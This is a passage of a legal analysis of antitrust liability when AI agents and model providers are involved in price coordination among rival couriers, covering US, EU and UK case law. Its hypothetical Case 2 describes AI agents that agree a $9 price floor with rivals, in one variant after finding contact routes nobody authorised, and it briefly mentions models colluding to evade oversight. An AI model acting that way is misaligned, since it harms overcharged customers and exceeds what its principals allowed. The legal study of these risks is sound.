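A model provider could train on its customers' data. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers can allow this by joining the Development Partner Program. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes a similar choice for firms that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. If all four couriers opted in, a later model could learn from their booking records. But that model would be trained months afterwards, so it would have no data on how many vans a rival has free today. Harrington adds that training is too complex for a firm to work out its rivals' data from the prices a vendor recommends.

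That is only a partial defence, because a client can benefit from a rival's data without being able to reconstruct it. The Third Circuit objected to software that gave each client "the benefit of their competitors' non-public data" when forming a recommendation. A court would probably care more about how recent and specific the data was than whether a client could reconstruct it, and on that measure general training is far less troubling than a live feed.

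Custom models carry a greater risk. Anthropic's terms allow a customer to have a model trained on its own data, only for its own use, and OpenAI says that custom models are not shared with anyone else. But these promises protect the account holder, which may be an application developer with all four couriers as clients. The developer could train one custom model on the four firms' records and use it to advise each of them. The couriers' data would then be pooled even though the provider had kept each customer's data separate. The developer would be the more likely hub, and the provider would be its supplier.

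Shared memory could pool data without any training. Many agents keep notes for later sessions. Suppose a developer stores the notes of all its clients' agents in one file so the agents can learn from each other. One courier's agent writes that it raised the Saturday price to $9.50 and kept 95% of its bookings. A rival's agent reads the note an hour later and raises its own price. The software is now pooling competitors' pricing data, although nobody designed it to do so.

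A provider might also build its own pricing product, as in Case 3. Anthropic's merchant agent is safer because it bases its recommendations on the store's own sales history. It would be more like Rainmaker if Anthropic added benchmarks drawn from competing stores. At the conference covered by MLex, Daniel Graulich, an adviser to an FTC commissioner, drew a similar distinction. He classed customised tools that do not really draw on competitors as low-risk and said concern tends to begin with tools that combine insights across competing firms. Among other things, he would ask how much of the market uses the tool and whether each firm can access only its own inputs.

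Pooling competitors' data could affect how they divide customers as well as how they set prices. Steptoe warns that an AI tool fed with competitors' confidential marketing results might learn that they earn more by pursuing different customers, and then steer them to do so. A product that pools couriers' data might detect that two firms are both losing money in the same district and advise one of them to leave, which would divide the city between them without any discussion.

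Finally, a company could run the agents itself. PYMNTS's *Amazon’s Seller AI Graduates From Chatbot to Operating System* (2026) describes the AI assistant that Amazon supplies to merchants on its marketplace, many of whom compete with each other. A company in this position can hold rivals' records on the same system without pooling them, just as an accountant can keep the books of two competing shops. The risk comes from using one merchant's records to advise another, or from giving the company's agents authority over all the merchants' prices.

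### The spreadsheet objection and a man named Bob

Vendors object that sharing a tool is ordinary business. ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to legal policy, made this argument to the Third Circuit in a brief supporting the hotels. It asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas, retailers by buying the same market research, or manufacturers by planning output with the same forecasting software.

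The Third Circuit called the warning "well taken" but thought the questions oversimplified the case. A spreadsheet works separately for each firm, but Rainmaker allegedly gathered private information from all the hotels and returned it to them as recommended prices, which took effect automatically. Each hotel was allegedly confident that the others would not undercut those prices. The judges described the software in the complaint as "a single decision-maker or hub".

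A general model falls between these examples. It contributes more judgement than a spreadsheet, which applies whatever formula its user enters. A courier that asks a model for a price relies partly on tendencies from the provider's training, such as the Gemini agents' tendency to open at exactly 3.00. But the differences the Third Circuit identified concern the movement of private data and the hotels' confidence in each other, not how sophisticated a program is. In Case 1 the model works separately for each courier, as a spreadsheet would, so that case belongs on the lawful side.

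Getting the formula from a common source does not change this. If an industry consultant had given every petrol station the same spreadsheet, the stations would still have needed to agree to use it, as the car dealers in the Ninth Circuit's 1960 case did with their price list. Today's General Counsel's *Decoding Algorithmic Price Fixing* makes the same distinction for AI. Firms may independently choose the same algorithm and set their own prices, but rivals that agree to use one AI model and adopt its prices are probably breaking the law.

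To illustrate unlawful conduct, the Third Circuit used Maureen Ohlhausen's 2017 question about "a guy named Bob", who collects rivals' confidential pricing plans and tells them all what to charge. Her question is a rule of thumb, but it helps sort the courier cases.

In Case 3 the provider is Bob. It collects the couriers' private prices and bookings and tells each of them what to charge. If the couriers know this and expect one another to follow the advice, the facts closely match the complaint that the Third Circuit allowed to proceed. If each courier believes that the product uses only that courier's records, the rim is missing. Harrington distinguishes a hub-and-spoke cartel from harm that a vendor causes without its subscribers' knowledge.

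In Case 1, Bob advises all four couriers, but he sees only public prices and forgets each client before he meets the next. A human consultant could not promise to forget, so in this respect a general model is a safer adviser to rivals than a person, as long as nobody gives it a memory shared across clients.

Bob collects no secrets in Case 4 either, so Ohlhausen's question does not settle that case. He does tell each courier that its three rivals have hired him and that price wars will end. Salespeople often mention a customer's competitors, usually to make the customer afraid of falling behind, and a courier that signed up out of that fear might hope to use the tool to win business from the other three. But no firm can end a price war alone, so the promise to end price wars is valuable only to a courier that expects its rivals to stop cutting prices too. The sales staff gave each courier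 a reason to expect that.

This resembles the conditional assurances that Toys "R" Us carried between toy makers, although in the Case 4 pitch the provider does not ask any courier to commit to a price. The outcome would probably depend on whether the couriers bought the product because of the promise, whether they then followed its prices, and whether internal messages show that the provider saw higher prices across the city as what it was selling. The facts look strong enough for a complaint to survive a motion to dismiss, but they do not yet prove a conspiracy.

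### When only the agents have made a bargain

In Case 2, the couriers' agents agree on a $9 price floor while arranging to hand over parcels. If four sales managers had done this, it would be plain price fixing. US law generally holds a company responsible for an unlawful agreement that an employee makes within the scope of the job, even if the employee ignored company policy. It is unsettled whether the same rule covers software.

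Contract law is of limited help. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms, so the agents' deals to hand over parcels could bind the couriers. But antitrust law depends on whether the firms shared an understanding about competition, and no one at any of the four firms had a price floor in mind.

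The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that liability depends on what the people involved agreed to do. On this view an agent is a tool, and the couriers have no agreement until a manager learns about the floor and keeps it. The manager's decision can then supply the missing commitment. Agents usually leave logs of their messages, so a plaintiff might be able to prove when that happened.

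Under this view, however, a firm could avoid responsibility by leaving its agent alone and not reading the logs. It would then be better off with an agent than with a sales manager who made the same deal. Adam Cella, a lawyer for a US House subcommittee on antitrust, told the conference covered by MLex that algorithms that learn to collude and "talk to each other" make it hard to say what an agreement is. He also expected companies to know when their tools were colluding.

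Comparing the agent to an employee is persuasive if the courier authorised it both to negotiate with rivals and to set prices without approval, because the floor then results from powers the courier chose to give it. The comparison is weaker if the agent was supposed to discuss only parcels and a manager approved every price without seeing the messages. It is weaker still if the agent found a way to contact rivals that nobody had given it. Criminal charges would be difficult in all three situations because prosecutors must prove intent.

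None of this makes the provider a party to the bargain. The agents negotiated for the couriers, using the couriers' information to pursue goals the couriers had set. Anthropic's terms make a customer responsible for all activity under its account. The people who overpaid for parcels never signed those terms, so the clause cannot bind them, but it does reflect who was directing the agents.

A plaintiff might answer that the provider was on every side of the negotiation, because all four negotiators were copies of its model. But joining a conspiracy takes knowledge and some commitment to its aim. If four human managers formed a cartel after attending the same business school, which taught them that price wars are ruinous, the school would not be a party to it. A provider that hosts the model has a closer connection than the school, since its servers process every message, but a telephone company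 also carries the calls of people who fix prices. If the provider discovered the floor and kept serving the couriers, it would be closer to the van-leasing company that keeps sending its mileage report, and it might face other kinds of liability for helping.

The answer could change if the provider ran the agents as its own service and had authority to set all four couriers' prices. Under a rule that a firm must answer for its agent's bargains, it matters whose agent it is. Hosting an agent should not by itself make it the provider's, because a courier that writes the agent's instructions and sets its limits is still directing it.

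Contracts may shift the cost of a lawsuit without deciding who is liable. Anthropic's customers must defend the company against third-party claims that arise from their data or from use that violates its usage policy. That duty does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. A provider accused of being a hub might therefore recover its costs from the couriers if the accusation was wrong, but probably not if it had joined their cartel.

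### Managing a cartel from outside the market

Hovenkamp thinks a company can belong to a cartel without taking part in the market itself. On this view, a model provider could be a member even though it delivers no parcels. He notes that some courts have been troubled because pricing programs are tools and not market participants, but the Sherman Act requires an agreement without specifying who must make it. Courts have applied the Act to agreements between a firm and its own customers and, long before the internet, to subscription services that circulated detailed price reports.

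Hovenkamp argues that sellers who report their costs, prices and sales to a software company and receive combined figures in return are exchanging information, which is often lawful. If the company also asks each seller to commit to charging the price it recommends, he considers the arrangement a full hub-and-spoke conspiracy, even though the sellers have made no agreement with each other on price. His standard for the rim is easier to meet than the Third Circuit's, which requires a horizontal agreement for a per se violation. He also thinks the Ninth Circuit was "quite wrong" to reject the claims against Cendyn in Las Vegas.

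He adds that models such as Claude and ChatGPT can easily calculate a cartel's best price if they have the right information. In the courier example, anyone who knows the $6 cost and the demand formula can work out that $10 maximises joint profit, and a spreadsheet could do it too. A model's ability to calculate the cartel price does not show that its provider has helped anyone charge it.

The provider of a general model can best defend itself by accepting that a hub can operate from outside the market, but arguing that it does not do what a hub does. Hovenkamp's cartel manager receives every seller's figures and obtains every seller's commitment to a price, while the provider in Case 1 does neither. Anthropic's terms leave customers to judge whether the model's answers suit their purpose and whether a person should review them, and do not require anyone to follow a suggested price. Morgan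 Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) gives similar reasons for Cendyn's win in the Las Vegas case. The provider has a stronger position than Cendyn because it does not sell pricing advice. Even if the Supreme Court adopted Hovenkamp's view and rejected the Las Vegas ruling, the provider in Case 1 should win.

This reply depends on how couriers use the model. The Third Circuit noted that courts applying the Sherman Act look at how the parties actually operate, so terms of service would not be decisive. If all four couriers let the model set their prices and never checked them, each would have delegated its pricing decision, whatever its contract said. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a binding delegation of this kind would restrain trade.

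*Cartel Management Services*, which Hovenkamp wrote with Thibault Schrepel, offers a more detailed test. The test is whether an intermediary implements coordination through delegation, defaults, monitoring or inducements to comply. A provider that only sells access to a model does not monitor couriers' prices for a cartel or reward them for following its advice. Couriers can delegate, but each decides separately whether to do so.

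Defaults are the provider's most likely weak point. Suppose the provider finds in testing that its model tends to start with high prices and respond slowly to price cuts, and keeps this tendency because business customers like the results. It would then have deliberately kept a default that raises prices in every market where couriers leave it unchanged. However, the couriers might not know about it, and without an agreement among them there would still be no rim.

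## Facilitating a cartel under European and UK law

A claim under EU or UK law can rest on a concerted practice between rivals, which is easier to prove than the agreement a US plaintiff usually has to show. EU law also applies to companies that help a cartel without operating in its market, so a provider faces more legal risk under European law than under US law.

### What counts as a concerted practice

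The concept rests on the principle that each firm must decide independently how to compete. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2012), a specialist UK court, reviewed the EU case law in an appeal by the supermarket chain Tesco. Under that case law, firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do or are expected to do, but they may not have any direct or indirect contact whose aim or effect is to influence a rival's conduct or reveal their own plans to a rival.

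Suppose a manager at one courier tells a manager at another that her firm will charge $9 from Monday, and he listens without replying. EU courts have held that even without an agreement, a firm's statement of its intentions can be enough to establish collusion if the other firm asked for it or accepted it, because the statement removes much of the uncertainty that makes firms compete.

A concerted practice also requires later conduct in the market and a causal link between the contact and that conduct. Courts presume the link if the second courier stays in business, so the courier has to prove that it ignored what it heard. A single meeting can be enough in some markets.

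### The booking system that capped discounts

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied these rules to shared software in *Eturas* (2016). EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment. Lithuanian travel agencies used a booking system called E-TURAS to sell holidays on their own websites. In August 2009 the director of Eturas, which ran the system, asked at least one agency by email to vote on cutting online discounts from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a message saying that from 2 pm the system would automatically reduce any discount above 3% to 3%, and that this would help "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

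Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law, and it fined all of them except the agency that had reported the practice. Several agencies said they had never received or read the message, so a Lithuanian court asked the Court of Justice whether it could presume that they knew its contents.

The Court of Justice ruled that sending the message did not on its own prove that the agencies knew of it, because they were entitled to the presumption of innocence. The sending could support a presumption that an agency knew if it was combined with other objective and consistent evidence. The agency could rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that it had not opened that part of the system.

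If an agency knew about the message, courts could presume that it had joined the concerted practice unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the practice to the authorities or produced other evidence to the contrary, such as a record of regularly giving discounts above 3%. A clear objection to the system's administrator could count as distancing, because an agency could not know who else had received the message. The cap did not implicate an agency that was unaware of the message unless other evidence showed that it had tacitly agreed.

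Competitors' knowledge and silence can therefore be enough to establish the rim, meaning the coordination between them. The agencies were free to exceed the cap, but that did not protect them. In the Las Vegas case, by contrast, it helped the defendants that the hotels could reject Cendyn's prices. The judgment did not decide whether Eturas itself was liable, because the Lithuanian court had asked only about the agencies.

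### The consultancy outside the market

The Court of Justice of the European Union had addressed the liability of outsiders three months earlier, in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). Makers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics, had formed two cartels that fixed prices and divided up customers and sales. For a fee, AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, organised meetings and took part in them, supplied the makers with sales data, offered to mediate when they quarrelled and encouraged them to compromise. The European Commission fined the consultancy €174,000 for each cartel.

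AC-Treuhand, which did not sell stabilisers, argued that the ban covers only firms that restrict their own conduct in a market. Advocate General Nils Wahl, who advised the judges, took a similar view. According to Steptoe, he thought a facilitator could be liable only if it was active in the affected market or a related one, or if the cartel restricted how it sold its own services. The judges disagreed, because nothing in the wording of Article 101 limits it to firms in the affected market, and because Wahl's reading would have left authorities unable to stop outsiders from actively helping cartels.

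The judgment requires the Commission to prove two things about a participant:

- It intended to contribute, through its own conduct, to the aims that the participants shared.
- It knew what the others were planning or doing, or could reasonably have foreseen it and was prepared to take the risk.

A firm must intend to help the cartel to be liable for facilitating it, but it need not know what the other participants did if it could have foreseen their conduct. AC-Treuhand clearly intended to help, because the purpose of its services was to achieve the cartels' aims. The judges refused to treat its work as "mere peripheral services". This suggests a difference between running a cartel and selling it something ordinary, but the judges did not define that difference.

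AC-Treuhand also objected that no EU court had previously condemned a consultancy for such work. The judges answered that a professional firm should have taken legal advice and expected this result. A provider therefore cannot use as a defence that it is the first of its kind to face a case.

A provider that earned only a small fee could still receive a large fine. The Commission normally starts from a firm's sales in the affected market, but AC-Treuhand had none, so the Commission set a lump sum. The judges rejected the argument that the fine should have been based on the consultancy's fees. The upper limit is 10% of a firm's total turnover, which for a large model provider could be far more than four couriers would pay it.

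### When a firm answers for its adviser

In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice had to decide the reverse problem, whether a company is liable for its adviser's collusion. According to Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, the company had hired the adviser to help it bid for a public contract, and the adviser colluded with other bidders.

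EU law treats employees as part of the firm they work for. An independent service provider is a separate business, so a client does not automatically answer for its acts. The client is liable only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The service provider was in fact acting under the client's direction or control.
- The client knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the service provider, and intended to contribute to them.
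- The client could reasonably have foreseen their anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

The third condition is the most controversial, because it requires no intention to help. Sanchez-Graells points out that the Court of Justice adapted it from a case about a firm that had attended cartel meetings. That firm had seen how its partners behaved and could predict what they would do next. A client that knows nothing of its adviser's dealings cannot predict them in this way, so he argues that courts could apply the condition only by speculating.

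His objection is weaker for a courier that lets its agent negotiate with rivals and set prices. Experiments have shown that agents can agree on prices when they exchange messages, so the courier has some reason to foresee the risk even if it never reads the logs.

An agent, however, is software, not an independent business. *Agentic AI*, by Prompers, Ford and colleagues, quotes the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which compare an algorithm to an employee or a consultant working under a firm's direction. Under the guidelines, the algorithm "remains under the firm's control", and the firm is liable for prices based on it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but if courts adopted the Commission's view, a courier would be liable for its own agent whether or not the third condition was met.

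### The UK test for passing on prices

The leading UK case is the Court of Appeal's *Argos Ltd and Littlewoods Ltd v OFT* (2006). Argos and Littlewoods sold toys through printed catalogues and had to set their prices about two months before publication, without knowing what the other would charge. The toy maker Hasbro wanted both to charge its recommended prices, but Argos was unlikely to commit unless it knew that Littlewoods would not undercut it.

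Hasbro's staff asked Argos and Littlewoods about their plans and used each retailer's answers to reassure the other. There was no evidence that the two retailers had spoken to each other. In May 2000 a Hasbro employee emailed Littlewoods a list of prices "that Argos have committed to". The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the competition authority at the time, fined both retailers. It would have fined Hasbro £15.59 million but reduced the fine to zero because Hasbro had come forward with information.

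The Court of Appeal upheld the finding of a three-way concerted practice. Its test applies when three things happen:

1. Retailer A tells supplier B what it plans to charge, and the circumstances show that A means B to share these plans with other retailers and so influence the market.
2. B passes the plans to retailer C, which can be assumed to know how A came to disclose them.
3. C uses the information in setting its own prices.

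All three firms are then parties to the concerted practice. The case is stronger if A also receives C's plans, but this is not essential.

The judges doubted that A would be liable if it was only reasonably foreseeable that B would pass on the information, though they did not have to decide the point. In Tesco's case, the tribunal rejected the OFT's argument that it was enough for a retailer to foresee that a supplier "might" pass on its prices. Retailers often have good reason to tell suppliers their prices. Tesco's suppliers, for example, printed the retail price on some packs of own-label cheese, so they needed it in advance. A courier might likewise have to enter its planned prices into software before the software is useful.

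The test covers what the two retailers must have had in mind, but not the supplier's state of mind. This made little difference in Hasbro's case because its staff knew what they were passing on. A software company might pass on a courier's prices without any of its staff realising. A UK court would then have to decide what the company needed to know to be liable, and *AC-Treuhand* would be an obvious starting point. UK competition law still generally follows EU rulings from before Brexit, although courts can depart from them.

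The CMA, which has since replaced the OFT, warned in its March 2026 statement on AI and collusion that a business may be breaking the law if it can "reasonably expect" a recommended price to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has said so. This seems to require less knowledge than the tribunal did in Tesco's case, and no court has tested the guidance.

The CMA also said that a company providing a pricing service could be liable if it bases its advice to rivals on confidential information from each, or helps them exchange sensitive information. In 2021, according to Addleshaw Goddard, the CMA called it "as yet unclear" whether authorities could object to some hub-and-spoke arrangements that involved no direct contact or meeting of minds. The CMA's 2026 statement does not resolve this, since both of its examples involve confidential information.

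Firms that report a cartel can receive leniency, meaning a reduced penalty or none. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it pays individuals up to £250,000 for information about cartels. Any of the couriers could therefore have a strong reason to report the others and the provider.

### The courier cases in Europe

In Case 1, the agents adapt to public prices, which EU law permits, so there is no concerted practice for the provider to assist. That could change if the provider announced to the couriers that its next version would not price below $9 unless they changed a setting. If the couriers read the announcement and kept using the default without objecting, the facts would closely resemble *Eturas*, even though the provider had pooled no data.

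Case 2 is riskier for the couriers in Europe than in the United States. Their agents had direct contact about future prices, and in the Commission's view each firm is responsible for its own agent. The couriers' best defence is that nobody at the firms knew about the price floor. *Eturas* protects firms that were unaware of a message, but it concerned mailboxes that people had to open. No EU ruling settles whether a courier is aware of a message once the agent it authorised to negotiate has read it, and a court could decide that it is.

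The provider in Case 2 knows nothing of the floor and does not intend to support it, so it should not be liable under *AC-Treuhand*. If a customer then sent it convincing evidence of the floor and it carried on as before, it would know about the cartel but would still be selling the same general service. EU courts hold silence against firms that attend cartel meetings, because silence encourages the cartel and makes it harder to discover. Extending this to a company that only hosts the software would be a large step, though a smaller one than in the United States.

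Case 3 is the strongest European case against the provider. The provider collects confidential data from rivals and uses it to advise each of them, which matches one of the CMA's examples and resembles part of AC-Treuhand's work. The UK retailer test fits less well because the couriers supply current prices and bookings instead of announcing future prices, and each receives only a recommendation. However, Van Bael & Bellis (2023) report that under the Commission's guidelines, a shared pricing tool that uses rivals' sensitive information may involve an unlawful exchange. The couriers' liability would still depend on what they knew about the data pool.

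In Case 4, the sales staff gave each courier the same reason to expect that its rivals would stop cutting prices. A courier that understood this and signed up without objecting would be in a similar position to an agency that read the Eturas message. Unlike the provider, though, Eturas also changed its software to enforce the cap. The couriers could point to Case 1, where prices reached $9 without any sales pitch. But if a court found that the pitch had led them to coordinate, they would have to prove that it did not affect their prices. The provider would be liable if its staff made the pitch in order to help the couriers avoid competing.

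### Signs that a provider knew

DLA Piper lists four facts that could show a generative AI provider was aware of anticompetitive use. This is a law firm's reading of EU law, and no court has adopted it.

- The provider markets its tool as useful for anticompetitive purposes, for example by telling traders that it can significantly raise prices across a market.
- Its licence agreements reveal such a purpose, as when it licenses a tool to several competitors so that they can coordinate secretly.
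- It receives complaints about anticompetitive conduct, from inside or outside the company, and does nothing.
- Its internal documents show that it knew of the risk of misuse and failed to take appropriate steps.

The first two would be strong evidence because they also suggest that the provider intended to help. An ignored complaint is harder to assess. If it named the firms and included the agents' messages, it could show that the provider knew about a particular cartel, but a vague complaint about high parcel prices would show very little.

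Courts should be most cautious with a provider's internal documents. A provider that tests its models in simulated markets will probably find some coordination, but that does not mean it knows of a particular cartel. If courts treated such results as knowledge, the providers that tested most carefully would create the most evidence against themselves.

DLA Piper also writes that a provider could be liable if it "should reasonably be aware" of the misuse. Taken alone, this standard is broader than the one in *AC-Treuhand*, which also requires an intention to contribute. The firm makes a more defensible point when it says that a provider generally cannot use its customer contracts to exclude its own liability under EU competition law.

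### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act regulates providers directly, whether or not their customers have formed a cartel. Under the version adopted in 2024, the duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

Providers must keep technical documentation that includes their acceptable-use policies. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. DLA Piper expects these policies to prohibit anticompetitive use, such as drafting a cartel agreement. However, the duty to document a policy does not require it to include such a ban, and a written ban does little to stop agents that coordinate without anyone asking them to.

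Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread widely through the value chain. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

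DLA Piper argues that large-scale breaches of competition law could meet this definition, since they can harm consumers and distort markets across the EU. The best example would be a popular model whose pricing behaviour raised prices in many industries at once, while coordination among four couriers in one city would be far too small to qualify.

The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is a serious obstacle. In experiments, small and cheap models kept prices high, and so did much older pricing programs. A provider could therefore argue that its most advanced model does not create the risk. The counterargument is that people are more likely to trust advanced models to run whole businesses, which would spread the same behavior much further.

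The Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, offers limited support for DLA Piper's reading. Its safety chapter lists a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems among the things providers should consider. DLA Piper takes this as a sign that the drafters had anticompetitive arrangements in mind, but AI safety researchers often use "collusion" to mean models helping each other evade human oversight. Competition is also not among the four systemic risks that providers must always assess under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

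A duty to report cartels to the European AI Office, which supervises these providers, is even less likely. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. An extra dollar on each parcel does not fit easily into any of these categories, and DLA Piper accepts that the question is unsettled.

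## Liability for assistance, defective products and negligence

Customers of a cartel who sue in the US have no clear equivalent of the European rule against facilitators. They could still accuse a model provider of assisting the couriers, supplying a defective product or failing to take reasonable care. The product and negligence claims are attractive because, in principle, neither requires an agreement among the couriers.

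### Joining a cartel and helping one

A company joins a conspiracy by committing itself to the common plan, but it can assist one without that commitment by making the plan easier to carry out.

The Seventh Circuit considered a borderline case in 2023, *Amory Investments LLC v. Utrecht-America Holdings, Inc.* (reproduced by FindLaw). Plaintiffs who accused chicken producers of running a cartel had also sued Rabobank, a lender to several of them. The bank's head of poultry lending had promised one producer that the bank would help, including by "preaching the gospel to other poultry companies", and the next day he wrote to a second producer advocating production cuts. Judge Frank Easterbrook saw only one-sided advice, of the kind taught in any introductory economics course. The complaint did not allege that the bank carried messages between producers, helped them detect cheating or even knew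 that they were coordinating.

Easterbrook added that banks and other intermediaries can be liable under section 1 of the Sherman Act if they "facilitate the making or enforcement of an agreement". He had in mind the work of a hub, not assistance in general. A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of Illinois Terminates Claims Against Bank In Antitrust Suit* (2021) reports that the trial judge in the same litigation had let a claim proceed against Agri Stats, the data company, because it had allegedly passed information between the producers. A model's advice to a courier that price cuts start price wars is closer to what Rabobank did than to what Agri Stats allegedly did.

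Private plaintiffs probably can't sue a company that only assisted in price fixing. In *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff may not bring an aiding-and-abetting suit under section 10(b), the main federal ban on securities fraud. The Sherman Act, like section 10(b), doesn't mention aiding and abetting, so the same reasoning would probably defeat a claim that a provider merely helped the couriers. This is an inference, because *Central Bank* was not an antitrust case. Prosecutors, however, can use a general federal statute to charge anyone who aids a federal crime, and price fixing is a felony, though they would have to prove intent.

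A provider that merely assisted a conspiracy would probably owe nothing under the Sherman Act, but one that joined could owe a lot. Customers who win a US antitrust case recover three times their loss, and each conspirator is liable for the full amount. In the courier example, customers overpay by $80,000 a month, so a month of conspiracy costs $240,000. The Supreme Court decided in 1981 that a conspirator who pays has no federal right to make the others contribute, so a provider that had joined might pay for everyone because it has the most money.

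Plaintiffs might turn to state law, since many states treat aiding and abetting another's wrong as a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. Judges would then look to three recent Supreme Court decisions about suppliers whose customers broke the law.

### Suppliers that know about misuse

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a terrorism statute that expressly covers aiding and abetting. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it. The justices unanimously held that these allegations did not state a claim for aiding and abetting the attack.

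The claim failed because the family had not shown that the companies knowingly and substantially helped with the attack itself, not because the companies lacked general awareness of their role. According to the syllabus, the official summary of the decision, courts weigh knowledge and help together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other. The syllabus also notes that the family identified no duty requiring the companies to cut off customers they discovered were using the service for illegal ends. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a concurrence quoted in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, called the holding "narrow in important respects" and warned that its principles might not suit other contexts.

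Two years later Mexico lost a case against American gun manufacturers. A federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, shields them from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their guns. Mexico relied on an exception, alleging that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. The Supreme Court held 9–0 that the Act barred the suit because the complaint did not plausibly allege that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers' unlawful sales (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*).

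The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion at length. She wrote that failures to act rarely count as aiding and abetting, and that an ordinary merchant is not liable for every criminal use of his goods, even if he knows that some buyers will misuse them. A plaintiff who accuses a company of aiding a whole category of crimes must show help that was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Mexico had not named the dealers or pointed to particular sales. It also gave no reason to think the manufacturers, who sold through independent distributors, tracked the conduct of dealers two levels down. A provider whose model reaches couriers through a cloud reseller and a software developer could make the same argument.

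Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales*, the morphine case, in which the authorities had warned the drug company that it was supplying lawbreaking doctors. The warning mattered because the company kept promoting the sales.

The third decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), concerned Cox, an internet company with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices linking subscribers' connections to illegal music sharing. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but according to Sony it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement. A jury awarded $1 billion.

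The justices reversed, holding that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can show that intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. Inducement means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts, such as advertising. A tailored service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, so it was not liable merely for knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it.

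Seven justices joined that opinion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to allowing only two ways to prove intent. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, an internet company could without liability sell a connection to a man who says its competitor has just cut him off for years of piracy.

### What carries over from Cox

*Cox* is a copyright decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) expects it to protect AI companies when users infringe copyright. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* expects the ruling to affect patent cases too, but neither publication discusses cartels.

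The Court's reluctance to extend liability to helpers should carry over to antitrust. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, cited *Central Bank* for the principle that Congress ordinarily creates such liability expressly. Copyright had decades of Supreme Court precedent on contributory infringement, and the majority still refused to go beyond that precedent. A plaintiff who asked the same justices to recognise a new claim for assisting a Sherman Act violation would start from a weaker position.

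The two-part test should not apply to a claim that the provider was itself a conspirator. In Case 3 the pricing product pools the couriers' private data, but it also helps each firm forecast demand and place its vans. It therefore has a substantial lawful use and isn't "tailored" to price fixing in the sense of *Cox*, but that would be no defence to a hub-and-spoke claim. A company that joins an agreement is liable for its own conduct, even if its product has other, lawful uses. Toys "R" Us, for example, ran a lawful chain of shops and was still liable for the boycott it organised.

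Inducement is still useful evidence in both kinds of case. The promise in Case 4 to end price wars is active encouragement through marketing, which the record companies could not show against Cox. Aiding and abetting requires someone else to commit a wrong. In Case 1, there is no wrong to induce or assist, because the couriers merely react to public prices.

Case 2 is harder once the provider knows. Suppose a parcel customer sends it logs in which the four agents settle on a $9 floor, and the provider keeps serving them all. Under the majority's reasoning, knowing and failing to act is not enough to make the provider liable. Sotomayor's approach leaves more room for liability, because the common law can treat a person who is substantially certain of a result as having intended it, as in her example of handing a gun to someone who will certainly shoot. Logs that identify four firms and a price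 are also far more specific than a notice about an internet address that a whole coffee shop might share.

The provider also differs from Cox in that its model writes the messages in which the couriers fix the price, while Cox carried its subscribers' data. A plaintiff could fairly say that this is more help than the platforms gave in *Taamneh*. But the model writes for whichever courier is directing it, and would write for any other customer on the same terms, so the extra help does not show that the provider wanted the cartel to succeed. The provider would probably win a private suit for assistance, unless it had done something special for the couriers after learning of the price floor.

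Copyright law separately holds a company vicariously liable if it can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. An appeals court found Cox not vicariously liable because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A model provider that charges by usage could make a similar defense against an equivalent claim over price coordination. The couriers carry fewer parcels at $9 than at $8, so their agents may even send the provider fewer requests. A fee based on the couriers' margins would weaken that defense.

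### Whether a high price can be a defect

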